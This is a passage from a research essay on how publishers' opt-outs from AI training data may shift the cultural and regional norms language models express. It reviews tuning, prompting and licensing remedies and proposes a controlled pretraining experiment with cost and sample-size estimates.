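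Removing text may also have an effect that lasts into a finished model. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V2 filtered out training data that reflected views specific to the United States, and that the model did worse on tests of alignment with that country. The lower scores could reflect lost knowledge as well as changed norms.

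### Tuning a model on local values

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, tried to teach models Sri Lankan values directly. They surveyed 205 people in Sinhala, Tamil and English and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed. They then used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news stories from 2009 to 2023 into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of the value it illustrated, and machine-translated these into Sinhala. The test had 1,000 items, and in each the model had to choose which of two statements was justifiable.

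| Model | Accuracy before tuning | After tuning | In Sinhala, before | In Sinhala, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (all parameters tuned) | 61.0% | 86.3% | 49.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.5% | 73.6% | 56.3% | 73.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 73.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% | 40.8% |

Some of the improvement comes from learning the answer format rather than values. Before tuning, 18.2% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were unusable, and afterwards none were. If the test counted those answers as wrong, the untuned model got about 75% of its usable answers right, and learning the format could account for roughly half of its gain. Format may also explain Aya's decline, because the tuned Aya model did well when it could write its own explanations.

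Several large models scored above 90% without any Sri Lankan tuning, and Gemma-4-31B reached 95.3%. Either the models had already learned these values, or the values are not especially Sri Lankan. The values include determination, health and generosity, and mentioning Sri Lanka in the prompt made little difference. Every training scenario supported a value, so the scenarios couldn't teach a model what Sri Lankans do when two values conflict. Muthugala and colleagues had no Tamil training data, and their majority rule left out values that matter mainly to minorities.

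This remedy depends on the kind of text that opt-outs can remove. The scenarios came from two local news outlets. If both had opted out, a developer that respected their choice would have needed another source.

One alternative is to tune models on survey answers, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did with two small models. They asked models to answer as members of 63 groups, defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. The only test question was how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10. They then trained each model on the most common answers of the five groups it matched worst, using about 200 other questions, none about religion.

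Before tuning, the five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, matched worst were all American. Tuning reduced the distance between the model's answers for those groups and their survey answers by 16.8% on average. It also made the match with Chinese groups 50.2% worse, because the model now rated God as more important whichever group it was speaking for. The five worst-matched groups were then all Chinese. The match with Slovak groups, whose average answer is close to the American one, improved by 10.4%, although the training data included no Slovak answers.

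Tuning the Chinese model Qwen3-4B on the answers of five Chinese groups worsened its match with four of them and raised the average distance by 13.9%, while its match with American groups improved. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or that its earlier post-training made it harder to change, but they tested neither idea. The Bielik result rests on one question about God, which is weak evidence about other norms, and it uses Slovakia as a stand-in for Poland, which the survey wave did not cover. Even so, it is a clear warning that a developer who corrects a global model for one region needs to check the others.

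Developers can also steer a model toward certain values while it is answering by adding a pattern to its internal activity. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) does this with Chinese social values, and patterns derived from Chinese text also steered four models in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The method strengthens what the model already represents, so it is unlikely to help with a norm the model never learned.

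### What naming the country does

Prompting is the cheapest remedy, and users can apply it themselves. Wedgwood and colleagues tested four ways of giving a model a cultural cue, using the 101 survey questions described earlier and 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much each cue reduced the distance between the model's answers and those of local people, which started between 0.31 and 0.37. Negative numbers mean the distance grew.

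| Model | Question in the local language, no country named | User says where they are from | Model answers as someone from there | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini closed about a fifth of the distance when they predicted a local person's answer. When users only mentioned their country, as someone asking for advice might, GPT-5.4 closed about 2% of the distance and Qwen moved slightly further away. The weak response to a user's country may be deliberate, since a developer may not want a model to assume that users share their country's majority view.

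The cues worked best on subjects where countries differ in well-known ways. Predictions about religion improved most, and the countries with the largest gains included Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and failed to predict its unusually high level in China. The model also overestimated how keen Argentines and Colombians are on science and technology. Wedgwood and colleagues describe what the models retrieve as a "coarse but directionally useful cultural schema".

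A coarse picture easily becomes a stereotype, as in the earlier test where a model greatly overestimated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage. Models are also poor at identifying which stereotypes people in a given country recognise. Spliethöver and colleagues gave four models statements that people recognise as stereotypes in some countries but not in others. With English prompts, the models correctly rejected only 13% to 21% of the statements that Americans do not recognise as stereotypes.

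A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. If local publishers in Jordan or India opted out, a model would probably still learn the broad norms there, because foreigners also write about religion in those countries. Writing about how far people trust their courts, or when a family forgives a divorce, is more likely to come from locals. If so, prompting would fail to restore the norms that opt-outs had damaged most.

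Models built for one language did not do better than global models. When predicting local answers, the Arabic model Jais moved 0.022 further from Arab respondents, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. The Hindi model Airavata improved by 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. Both regional models are much smaller than the global ones, and this difference in size may matter more than where their training text came from.

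### When post-training hides, corrects or amplifies a loss

A simple formula brings these cases together. Let P be the share of answers in which a model would accept some practice after pretraining, T the share of post-training examples that accept it, and k the weight of post-training, from 0 to 1. The finished model then accepts the practice in this share of its answers:

(1 − k)P + kT

Suppose that publishers' opt-outs lower P from 40% to 37.9%, as in the earlier example, and that k is 0.9. The result depends on whether the examples change too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, changing the mix from 40% to 60% moved one model's answers by 46 points, or 2.3 points per point of change in the mix. The last row below uses that rate, and the other numbers are invented.

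| Example answers used in post-training | Change in the finished model's acceptance |
|---|---|
| Unaffected by the opt-outs | −0.2 points |
| Shift as much as the web text | −2.1 points |
| Shift as much as the web text, and tuning exaggerates the shift | −4.6 points |

Post-training hides the loss when a developer uses the same examples regardless of what is missing from the web text, particularly if the examples teach neutral answers. The loss could still show in languages with few examples, where k is probably lower, or in everyday questions unlike the examples.

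To correct the loss, a developer has to set T using evidence about the region that the opt-outs did not remove, such as a new survey. The Sri Lankan and Polish experiments suggest that this can work for some models, but it risks harming other models or worsening the match with other countries. This approach also covers only the norms that someone thought to ask about. A developer can use survey answers to write examples about divorce, but not about what a daughter-in-law in Lucknow owes her husband's aunt, because no survey includes that question.

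Later training is most likely to amplify a slant when its examples come from sources with the same gaps as the pretraining data. If a developer has another model write its Hindi examples, and that model also learned from a web without Indian publishers, the examples will repeat the slant the developer's model already has. Supervised fine-tuning could then enlarge it, and preference data would do little to remove it if both answers take the same stance.

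## How could the effect be tested directly?

A direct test would be to train the same small model from scratch many times, with and without the text that a region's opt-outs remove, and compare the norms the models express. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without opted-out text for English, but compared their skills instead of their norms. A university group with a moderate computing budget could add the comparison of norms. The main difficulty is telling a small effect from chance differences between training runs.

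### Which regions to choose

The test needs to cover one region with its own language and one that shares its language with other regions. Losing local text may make a model rely more on other languages in the first region, but may hardly matter in the second if local text is already a small minority of the text in the shared language. A result from one region would therefore be weak evidence about the other.

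Hungary is a good choice for a region with its own language. Lawenda has published the opt-outs site by site, labelling each one as probably set by a platform or by the site's owner. About half of the Hungarian opt-outs come from robots.txt files that appear on only one site. A Czech test would mainly measure the loss of online shops, because one platform's default produces most Czech opt-outs.

South Africa could be the region that shares a language. About 30% of its news sites block AI crawlers, so there is text to remove. The team would have to build its own list of opted-out sites and check by hand how well its rules identify South African writers. Every site it assigns wrongly makes the versions of the training data more alike and the effect harder to find.

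For both countries, the team should use web pages collected before August 2023, when the rush to block AI crawlers began, and delete the sites that opt out today. A "full" corpus built from newer crawls would already be missing part of the text under study. Lawenda's Hungarian list has the same gap because it comes from recent crawls, so the team would need to check the robots.txt files of sites that appear only in old crawls.

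### Five versions of the training data

| Version | Text about the region |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything in the old crawls |
| Opt-out | Everything except the sites that opt out |
| Random loss | Everything except randomly chosen insider sites with the same number of tokens |
| No insiders | Only text by outsiders |
| Substitution | Opted-out sites removed, with outsiders' text about the region in their place |

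The difference between the opt-out and full versions is the total effect of the opt-outs, which combines having less local text with losing particular writers. The random-loss version separates the two. In the earlier example of unmarried couples, publishers' opt-outs lowered acceptance by 2.1 points but a random loss raised it by 1.8, so losing those particular writers accounted for a drop of 3.9 points. Without the random-loss version, the team would see only the 2.1-point drop. The team should remove whole sites at random, as opt-outs do, and draw a new selection for each training run.

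Comparing the no-insiders version with the full one gives a rough upper limit on the effect that opt-outs by a region's own people could have. Comparing the substitution and opt-out versions tests the LessWrong essay's prediction most closely, because it shows whether the model's norms shift when outsiders' accounts replace the removed text.

All five versions must have the same number of tokens, and the model should train on each document only once, because repetition blurred the comparison in the Norwegian project. The team can meet both conditions by replacing deleted text with an equal amount of text on neutral subjects, such as software manuals.

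For Hungary, the replacement text should be in Hungarian, or the models would also differ in how well they know the language. Machine-translated manuals would work. They would also make the comparison with the substitution version fairer, since outsiders write little about Hungary in Hungarian and the team would have to translate their text too. But nearly all the Hungarian in the no-insiders version would then be translated, so unnatural language could cause part of any difference.

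A real opt-out leaves articles republished on other sites in place, so the team should delete the opted-out sites first and remove duplicates afterwards. If duplicates were removed first, the software might keep a newspaper's own copy of an article and discard the republished one. Deleting the newspaper's site would then remove the only remaining copy.

### Measuring norms before and after post-training

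Small models often can't answer a questionnaire before post-training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found that partly trained models often gave no valid answer to multiple-choice questions, even after five worked examples. The team instead checked which of two sentences, differing in a few words, the model gave a higher probability. A study of norms could do the same with a pair in which one sentence calls a divorce a disgrace and the other calls it a relief.

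Every model should then go through identical post-training, with the same examples in the same order and no text from the deleted sites. Afterwards, the team would repeat the sentence test and add the survey questions and open requests for advice described earlier. It would also put the survey questions to a new sample of people in each country. The local people who rate the advice should not know which version of the data each model was trained on.

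The Hungarian tests should be in both Hungarian and English. The South African tests can all be in English, with the country named in half of them.

Repeating the sentence test after post-training shows how much of the difference between the full and opt-out models remains. If the models differ by four points before post-training and one point after, post-training has hidden three quarters of the effect, and k in the earlier formula would be 0.75. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes changed little during post-training, but stereotypes may be harder to shift than views on divorce.

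### How many runs each version needs

Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of σ between runs that differ only in their random starting numbers, known as seeds, and the team wants to detect a difference of δ between two versions. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each version needs about this many runs:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

With σ at 1.5 points and δ at 2 points, n is 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs per version. Samples this small need about one extra run, which makes 10. Both inputs are assumptions. The value of δ comes from the invented example of publishers' opt-outs, and no study has reported how much regional norms vary between runs.

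The closest published figures concern stereotypes and political opinions. Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Nine came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), which covers models of five sizes, each trained with nine new seeds. Liu and colleagues measured the variation that post-training adds.

| Source of the variation | Standard deviation | Runs per version to detect 2 points |
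|---|---|---|
| Assumed value | 1.5 points | 9 |
| Stereotypes, StereoSet test (Yahia and colleagues) | 0.84 points | 3 |
| Stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs test (Yahia and colleagues) | 1.21 points | 6 |
| Political opinions after supervised fine-tuning, steadiest model (Liu and colleagues) | 2.3 points | 21 |
| Political opinions after supervised fine-tuning, least steady model (Liu and colleagues) | 4.2 points | 70 |

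The stereotype figures are averages over many subjects, and scores on single subjects vary far more between seeds. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.44 points across the ten seeds, compared with 3.94 for the whole CrowS-Pairs test. That range implies a standard deviation of about 6 points, so detecting a two-point shift would take roughly 150 runs per version. A study of the size proposed here could therefore detect a shift in the average of many norms, but probably not a two-point shift in views on divorce alone.

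The variation from post-training is cheaper to deal with, because the team can post-train each model several times and average the results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instructions with three seeds and found that some biases almost vanished with one seed and were strong with another, while averages were more reliable. If the two kinds of variation are independent and the team post-trains each model m times, then

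σ² = σ_pre² + σ_post² / m

Assuming 1.21 points for pretraining and 3.3 for post-training (the middle value among the three models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned), each version needs 49 pretraining runs with one round of post-training per model, or about 10 with ten rounds.

However, extra rounds of post-training can't replace new pretraining runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) pretrained BERT, an older language model, with different random seeds and tuned each copy five times. The copies' average scores on a gender-bias test varied about twice as much as they would have if the pretraining seed made no difference.

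Detecting an effect of one point instead of two takes four times as many runs. The effect in an ordinary region may be smaller than two points, because that figure is based on opt-outs removing 15 of 80 insider documents, far more than the 3% estimated for such a region. Testing four comparisons instead of one raises the requirement from 9 runs to 13 if the team tightens the significance threshold to account for them, so the team should name its main comparison in advance.

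The test could also start with only the full and no-insiders versions. If removing all insider text makes no visible difference, removing a small part of it is unlikely to. The exception is a region where the effects of losing different groups of writers cancel out, which would show only in the spread of answers.

### What it would cost

One full corpus can contain both regions' text, so the study needs nine versions, the full one plus four for each country. At ten runs each, that is 90 runs. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports that training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens takes around 1,000 hours on one H100 AI chip. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 790 hours on the GH200 chip for a slightly larger model and the same number of tokens.

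The whole study would therefore take about 90,000 chip-hours. In October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, pretraining would cost $247,000 to $318,000. Starting with only the full and no-insiders versions would take 30 runs and cost $82,000 to $106,000. These figures leave out post-training, failed runs, the new surveys and the raters' pay.

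Academic groups have used more computing time than this. The Norwegian project used three times as many hours, and *DataDecide* (2025), which compared 25 mixtures of training data, used about 820,000. Yahia and colleagues tested the *DataDecide* models for stereotypes, including some trained with one source left out. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. They tested one model per mixture, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

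A model of this size would learn little Hungarian from a corpus with the web's usual mix of languages. The team might have to make Hungarian a fifth of the data, which would probably reduce the influence of other languages on the Hungarian answers. Finding no effect in a small model also wouldn't rule one out in a much larger commercial chatbot.

### Starting from a partly trained model

The team could save about 90% of the computing by training one model most of the way and varying only the last tenth of its data. The results would also be less noisy. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) finished the same 1.6-billion-parameter model three times with different data, and the model's average score on skills had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

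The variation is low partly because the three models shared 90% of their training, so they would also share whatever they had already learned about a region. In one model that Yahia and colleagues followed, stereotypes formed mostly in the first 7% of pretraining, which this method never changes. Changing only late training is better suited to a preliminary question, such as whether newspapers or forums have more influence on norms. The team could start from a model trained without insider text and add one kind of it at a time, though this may exaggerate the influence of each.

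### Estimating the influence of single documents

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a document were missing, without training a new model. For a document z and a piece of text q that the model might produce, the score is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇L(z) describes how that error changes with each of the model's parameters. ∇L(q) does the same for the text of interest, and H describes the curvature of the error over all the training data. A high score means removing the document should make the text harder for the model to predict. H is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

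In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three approximations against models trained without the relevant text. Sentences that contained the grammar or fact in question scored higher on average, but the sentences ranked most influential were often only indirectly related to it. When the fact linked two names, such as Paris and France, only 19% of the top ten sentences contained both names, and 66% contained just one.

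Norms are likely to be harder to trace. If fifty newspapers print similar editorials about divorce, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may get a score near zero. But the model's answers could change if all fifty opt out. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that influence functions tend to miss such group effects and to give different results when the model is retrained with a different seed.

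Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied a related method to text with a moral purpose. They tuned a small model on 118 passages about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the animal welfare set, with each of five seeds. For general questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the ten did.

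The experiment by Brazilek and colleagues shows only that text about animal welfare helps a model predict more text about animal welfare. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the edits shape models' values, because an article defending battery cages might have scored just as high. They acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says.

Influence scores could help a team choose which sites to remove in a full experiment. Checking the scores still requires retraining, which took about 5,700 chip-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

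### Natural experiments

Sometimes many sites in one country leave the training data at about the same time. In September 2024, Denmark's Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024) announced that Common Crawl had stopped collecting pages from a number of Danish media companies and would also review its existing archive to remove their content. Researchers could compare models trained before and after that date, using Swedish to account for changes that affect all languages:

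effect = (Danish after − Danish before) − (Swedish after − Swedish before)

If acceptance of some practice fell from 70% to 65% in Danish answers and from 68% to 65% in Swedish ones, subtracting the Swedish change from the Danish one would give an estimated effect of −2 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used it to estimate, without training a second model, how well models memorise passages. The method works there because researchers can score each passage separately, whereas a norm may depend on thousands of documents.

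The Danish withdrawal was also incomplete. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the Danish publishers' content was still available in Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl's director replied that nobody there had said the removal was immediate or complete. Commercial developers may also have their own copies of the content or licences to use it, and they change their post-training with each new model. If Swedish publishers opted out in the same years, the comparison would understate the effect. Training small models on crawls from before and after September 2024 would remove the differences in post-training, but the later crawls would still contain newer events and opinions.

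The Czech and Slovak platform default of 2026 has a clearer date, but it mostly affects product pages. It could instead help test whether developers respect opt-outs at all, because many of the platform's shops don't have the line refusing AI training. If later models know less about new products sold only by shops with the line, developers are probably leaving those shops' pages out of their training data. Shops that changed the setting may differ from the rest in other ways, so researchers would need to compare shops of similar size and popularity.

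## How can a region be represented without overriding its creators' refusals?

An opt-out can affect people who had no part in it. When a Hindi publisher refuses AI training, it decides only about its own articles, but any loss of representation affects everyone who asks a chatbot for advice in Hindi. The publisher is hardly to blame, since nobody owes a company their writing to make its product suit their neighbours. The developer who sells the product arguably has the duty to find representative text. But the users lose out whoever is at fault, and people who have thought about the problem disagree on whether consent or representation should take priority.

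### Limiting refusals or asking first

Critics think opt-outs widen the gap between rich and poor countries and between large and small companies. A small developer loses access to text and also has to find opt-outs and apply them under different national laws. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily absorb the cost of that work. The argument is stronger for companies than for countries, because news sites in poorer countries seem to opt out less often than those in richer ones.

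In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, the composer Ed Newton-Rex (2024) argues that opt-outs protect creators too little and that developers should ask permission first. He cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said that AI developers must ask copyright holders before using their work. Yet when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. Newton-Rex thinks this is because most people never learn that they can opt out. He adds that refusals often come too late, because developers can't recall a model they have already released for download, and new models may learn from text that older models wrote after training on the refused works.

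The two figures could also differ because not everyone who wants to be asked would refuse, and some AudioSparx members may have been content with the deal. Even so, the poll makes it hard to treat silence as consent. If most creators who say nothing would want a say, the low opt-out rates in many countries reflect a lack of awareness as much as approval, and refusals could rise steeply once people know they can opt out.

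### When a community would rather be absent

Some people would rather be missing from a model than appear in it on someone else's terms. For *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada. Two writers whose racial identities are under-represented in literature and in models' output were keen to contribute, and one of them said that models needed more diversity. But a Black writer feared that a model blending everyone's work would encourage "deracialized" art and mainly benefit white people in positions of power. Another writer, who had published throughout a gender transition, was happy for readers to find the older work online, where they could see when it was written, but feared that the same words in a model could be used against their community.

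The team chose its interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't show which view is more common, but they suggest that consent depends on who is asking and why. One poet would have been much more interested in opting in if they had known what the result would be. Many of the writers distinguished non-profit projects from companies that could afford to pay.

Indigenous data governance extends this kind of condition from individuals to whole peoples. In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga holds that Māori should govern data from or about Māori, whoever stores it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has applied this idea to recordings of spoken Māori. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition tools and declined to give the recordings to large technology companies. Under its licence, the broadcaster is a guardian of the recordings, and the benefits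 must return to the people they came from.

Copyright opt-outs don't let communities refuse as a group, because the right to refuse belongs to whoever owns the copyright. A publisher could license a book of Māori stories over the objections of the people who told them. A collective right to refuse would prevent that, but someone would have to decide who speaks for the group, and a Māori novelist who wanted their work in the data might be overruled.

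It is also hard for a community to keep itself out of a model completely. If it withdraws everything its members have written, the model can still answer questions about it from what missionaries, officials and travellers wrote. Those answers would then rely entirely on outsiders' accounts instead of a mix of sources, unless the developer also agreed that the model should decline such questions. Withdrawal makes more sense when the community has another use for its text, as Te Hiku Media did, or wants to bargain over the terms.

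### Whose text each remedy brings back

The proposed remedies differ in whose text they restore. In the earlier example of 100 documents about unmarried couples, opt-outs removed 12 documents by publishers and 3 by other people in the region. The table adds some possible remedies to this example, with invented numbers.

| Situation | Insider share | Acceptance of the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opt-outs | 80% | 40% |
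| After the opt-outs | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| The 12 publishers' documents return under paid licences | 79.4% | 40.6% |
| A compulsory licence returns all 15 documents | 80% | 40% |
| 15 old documents by insiders, one of them accepting, replace the missing ones | 80% | 33.2% |
| Developers must ask first, and half of the publishers and outsiders agree but only 5% of other insiders | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The old documents restore the insider share exactly but move acceptance further from its starting point. Asking first has the largest effect, and it moves the data towards outsiders' views, as critics of opt-outs fear, because most ordinary writers never answer the request and their text is left out along with that of people who object. Supporters of asking first could fairly reply that a developer who wants those writers should try harder to reach them. But that would be expensive, and a developer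 in a hurry would probably sign up only a few large organisations.

### Paid licences and library agreements

Paid licensing respects a creator's refusal while letting them lift it for a price. The licence OpenAI was offered before ANI sued would have covered ANI's digital media, videos, images, photographs and news, according to Bar & Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge who refused ANI an injunction thought that needing licences from many sources would make language models economically unviable. The Indian committee rejected voluntary licensing for a similar reason, and also feared that it would shut out start-ups.

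Licences of this kind add the norms of professional newsrooms, mostly those large enough to negotiate. They leave out bloggers, preachers and people who write on family forums, because no company will bargain with each of them. A forum's owner could sell its members' posts in bulk, but would then be consenting for people who may not know about the sale.

National libraries can cover more of a society. The collection that Norway's national library opened to researchers with the rightholders' agreement includes romance novels, religious books and small local papers that no AI company would license one by one. It still represents only people who found a publisher. A library is also likely to be more acceptable than a company to writers who, like some of those Gero and colleagues interviewed, would treat a non-profit differently.

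The Norwegian permission covered research into what the works contribute to a model, and a licence for commercial chatbots would be a different agreement. The team retrained after some rightholders objected, which is a good sign for consent but also means that even an agreed collection can shrink.

### India's licence without an opt-out

India's proposal gives priority to representation. The department for industry and internal trade (DPIIT) set up the eight-member committee behind it in April 2025, according to The Week's *Govt panel proposes blanket licence for AI firms to use copyrighted works* (2025). Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) lists government officials, lawyers, academics and the technology industry association NASSCOM among the committee's members, but no organisation of writers or publishers.

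Under the committee's plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and its owner could not refuse. In return, they would pay a fixed percentage of the worldwide revenue from the finished AI system. A new non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies, which would pay creators who had registered their works. Developers would also have to pay for systems they had already trained. If a creator sued for unpaid royalties and the developer denied using the work, the developer would have to prove that it had not used it.

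In principle, the licence would cover almost everyone's text, from a national newspaper to a village forum, and so preserve the mix of norms on the accessible web. Fewer creators would be paid. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) points out that creators would have to register to receive anything, so the people least likely to know about opt-outs would probably also miss out on royalties. Those who registered might not get much. In a hypothetical case where a developer owed $100 million and 20 million people had registered, each would receive $5 before costs.

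The licence would also permit, but not require, developers to use Indian text. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, warns that a charge on worldwide revenue may discourage companies from training on Indian data at all, which would cause the under-representation the committee wants to prevent. This is plausible because the charge depends on revenue rather than on the amount of text used. A developer that already pays has no financial reason to limit its use of Indian writing, but one that uses only a little has a reason to drop it altogether to avoid the charge. The burden of proof would make dropping it harder, since the developer would have to show that none was left.

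The Centre also expects some creators to move their work behind paywalls, because the licence covers only lawfully accessed text. In the example of 100 documents, if half of the publishers' 20 documents moved behind paywalls and developers did not pay for access, acceptance would be 37.8%, almost the same as after the opt-outs. Developers could therefore lose much the same text under a licence that forbids refusal, and human readers would lose free access to it too.

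SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights organisation, opposes the plan on grounds of consent. Its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* argues that creators would lose control over their work in return for speculative and probably negligible payments. It proposes asking permission first and paying creators both upfront and from later revenue, with compulsory licences only for narrow public purposes such as education, healthcare and non-commercial research. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation suggests letting creators opt out of the licence as a compromise. It thinks developers would lose less data this way than they do under the European opt-out. That seems reasonable, because opting out would mean giving up royalties in India but not in Europe.

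The plan has made little visible progress. The committee took comments on its first paper until January 2026 and promised a second, on copyright in AI output, by February. In October, the Hindustan Times article *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the second paper did not yet exist.

A court ruling has meanwhile weakened the plan's legal basis. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court took the preliminary view that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law that requires no licence. Parliament could still impose a charge, but it would be charging for a practice that a court has provisionally found lawful. ANI has appealed. OpenAI has also challenged part of the ruling and wants the court to hold that Indian copyright law cannot cover training abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's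 *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). If OpenAI succeeds, a licence based on the present law would cover few of the models that Indians use most, because their developers could train them elsewhere. Indian developers would then be the most exposed to the charge, and critics say they also suffer most from opt-outs.

### Openly licensed text

A developer can avoid the dispute by using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for anyone to use. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) contains 154.56 billion tokens of such text in German from 41 sources, and anyone can download it. Every document had to have an explicit open licence that allows commercial use. Gienapp and colleagues started with the German part of an earlier open collection, where their stricter rules cut 112 billion usable tokens to 70 billion,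 and then added new sources.

People often assume that open text carries dated or official norms. The contents of the German Commons support the first half of that claim:

| Type of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Newspapers from three historical archives | 47.0% |
| Out-of-copyright books and periodicals in the largest collection of this kind | 31.9% |
| Subtitles of openly licensed YouTube videos | 9.4% |
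| Parliamentary, legal and other political text | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia articles | 1.9% |
| Discussions among Wikipedia editors and comments on an Austrian newspaper's site | 0.8% |

The largest newspaper archive covers 1671 to 1994, and almost all the current journalism comes from Wikinews, a volunteer project that supplies about 0.01% of the tokens. The exact proportions are uncertain because some of the paper's tables list 35 billion tokens of web text and others list 20 billion. News and cultural text make up most of the collection either way, at about 75% with the higher figure and 82% with the lower.

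Official text is less of a problem in this corpus than the assumption suggests. Parliamentary records and court decisions are a small part of it, and parliamentary debates record people who disagree. The assumption fits some other collections better, such as KL3M. Gienapp and colleagues describe it as an English collection of 1.35 trillion tokens that comes mainly from government records and excludes Wikipedia because of its licence conditions.

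There is little direct evidence on whether old text gives a model old norms. The team acknowledges that its collection has a "nostalgia bias", too much formal writing from institutions and probably a Western Protestant slant, but it did not train a model on the collection to measure any of these. It ran a toxicity classifier, software that scores text for hostility and violence, on about 385,000 paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 7, none scored above 3 in any category, and results differed little between types of text.

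That result counts against the archive being full of open abuse, but it is limited evidence about norms, because polite text can still express dated ones, as when an 1890s advice column tells a wife to obey her husband. The sample also took at most 10,000 paragraphs from each source, so the three newspaper archives supplied no more than 8% of it, although they hold 47% of the tokens. The best evidence from finished models is still a single output, a hostile stereotype produced by a Polish model trained on text from before 1918. A model trained mostly on the German Commons would probably express dated views on marriage or religion, but it would have to be surveyed to find out how dated they are.

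Each document in the collection is labelled with its source, so developers can leave out the newspapers and books, though only about 27 billion tokens would remain. They can also add the collection to ordinary web text, where its influence would depend on how much modern German text they have.

For formerly colonised countries, open text may also overrepresent outsiders. Much of the out-of-copyright writing in English about 19th-century India is probably by British officials, missionaries and travellers, so a developer who relied on it could respect every living creator's refusal and still increase the share of text written by outsiders. Anyone may legally use these books, whatever the people they describe think of them.

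The newspaper comments in the German collection suggest a better way to get recent text. Researchers released them under an open licence in cooperation with *Der Standard*. They are only 0.06% of the tokens, but they show ordinary people arguing about current events, which the archives can't supply. Other newspapers could release their readers' comments, if the readers agreed, while still refusing training on their articles.

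### Paying people to write for post-training

Developers can also ask people in a region to write new text for post-training. In the Aya project, which the research arm of the AI company Cohere released in 2024, about 3,000 volunteers wrote and corrected examples in 65 languages, and anyone can use the results. A developer could pay people to write examples about their region's norms, choosing the writers by age, religion, class and district. This would include people who have never published anything. It would still miss people who have no time to take part, and it would miss those who can't write unless the project also recorded speech.

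Consent is clearer for commissioned text than in any of the other arrangements, because the writers know what the text is for before they write it. The volume can also be small, since a few thousand examples can change the stance a model takes. With so few examples, the commissioner's choices matter a great deal, and a majority rule like the Sri Lankan project's would leave out minorities.

The earlier formula for post-training shows how much that choice could matter. Suppose that 30% of a region's people accept unmarried couples living together, that 37.9% of the model's answers after pretraining present the practice as acceptable, and that post-training has a weight of 0.9. If 30% of the commissioned examples present it as acceptable, 30.8% of the finished model's answers will too. If the developer keeps only examples of the majority view, the figure is 3.8%. The second model would misrepresent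 nearly a third of the region's people, even though it was trained on the work of willing, well-paid local writers.

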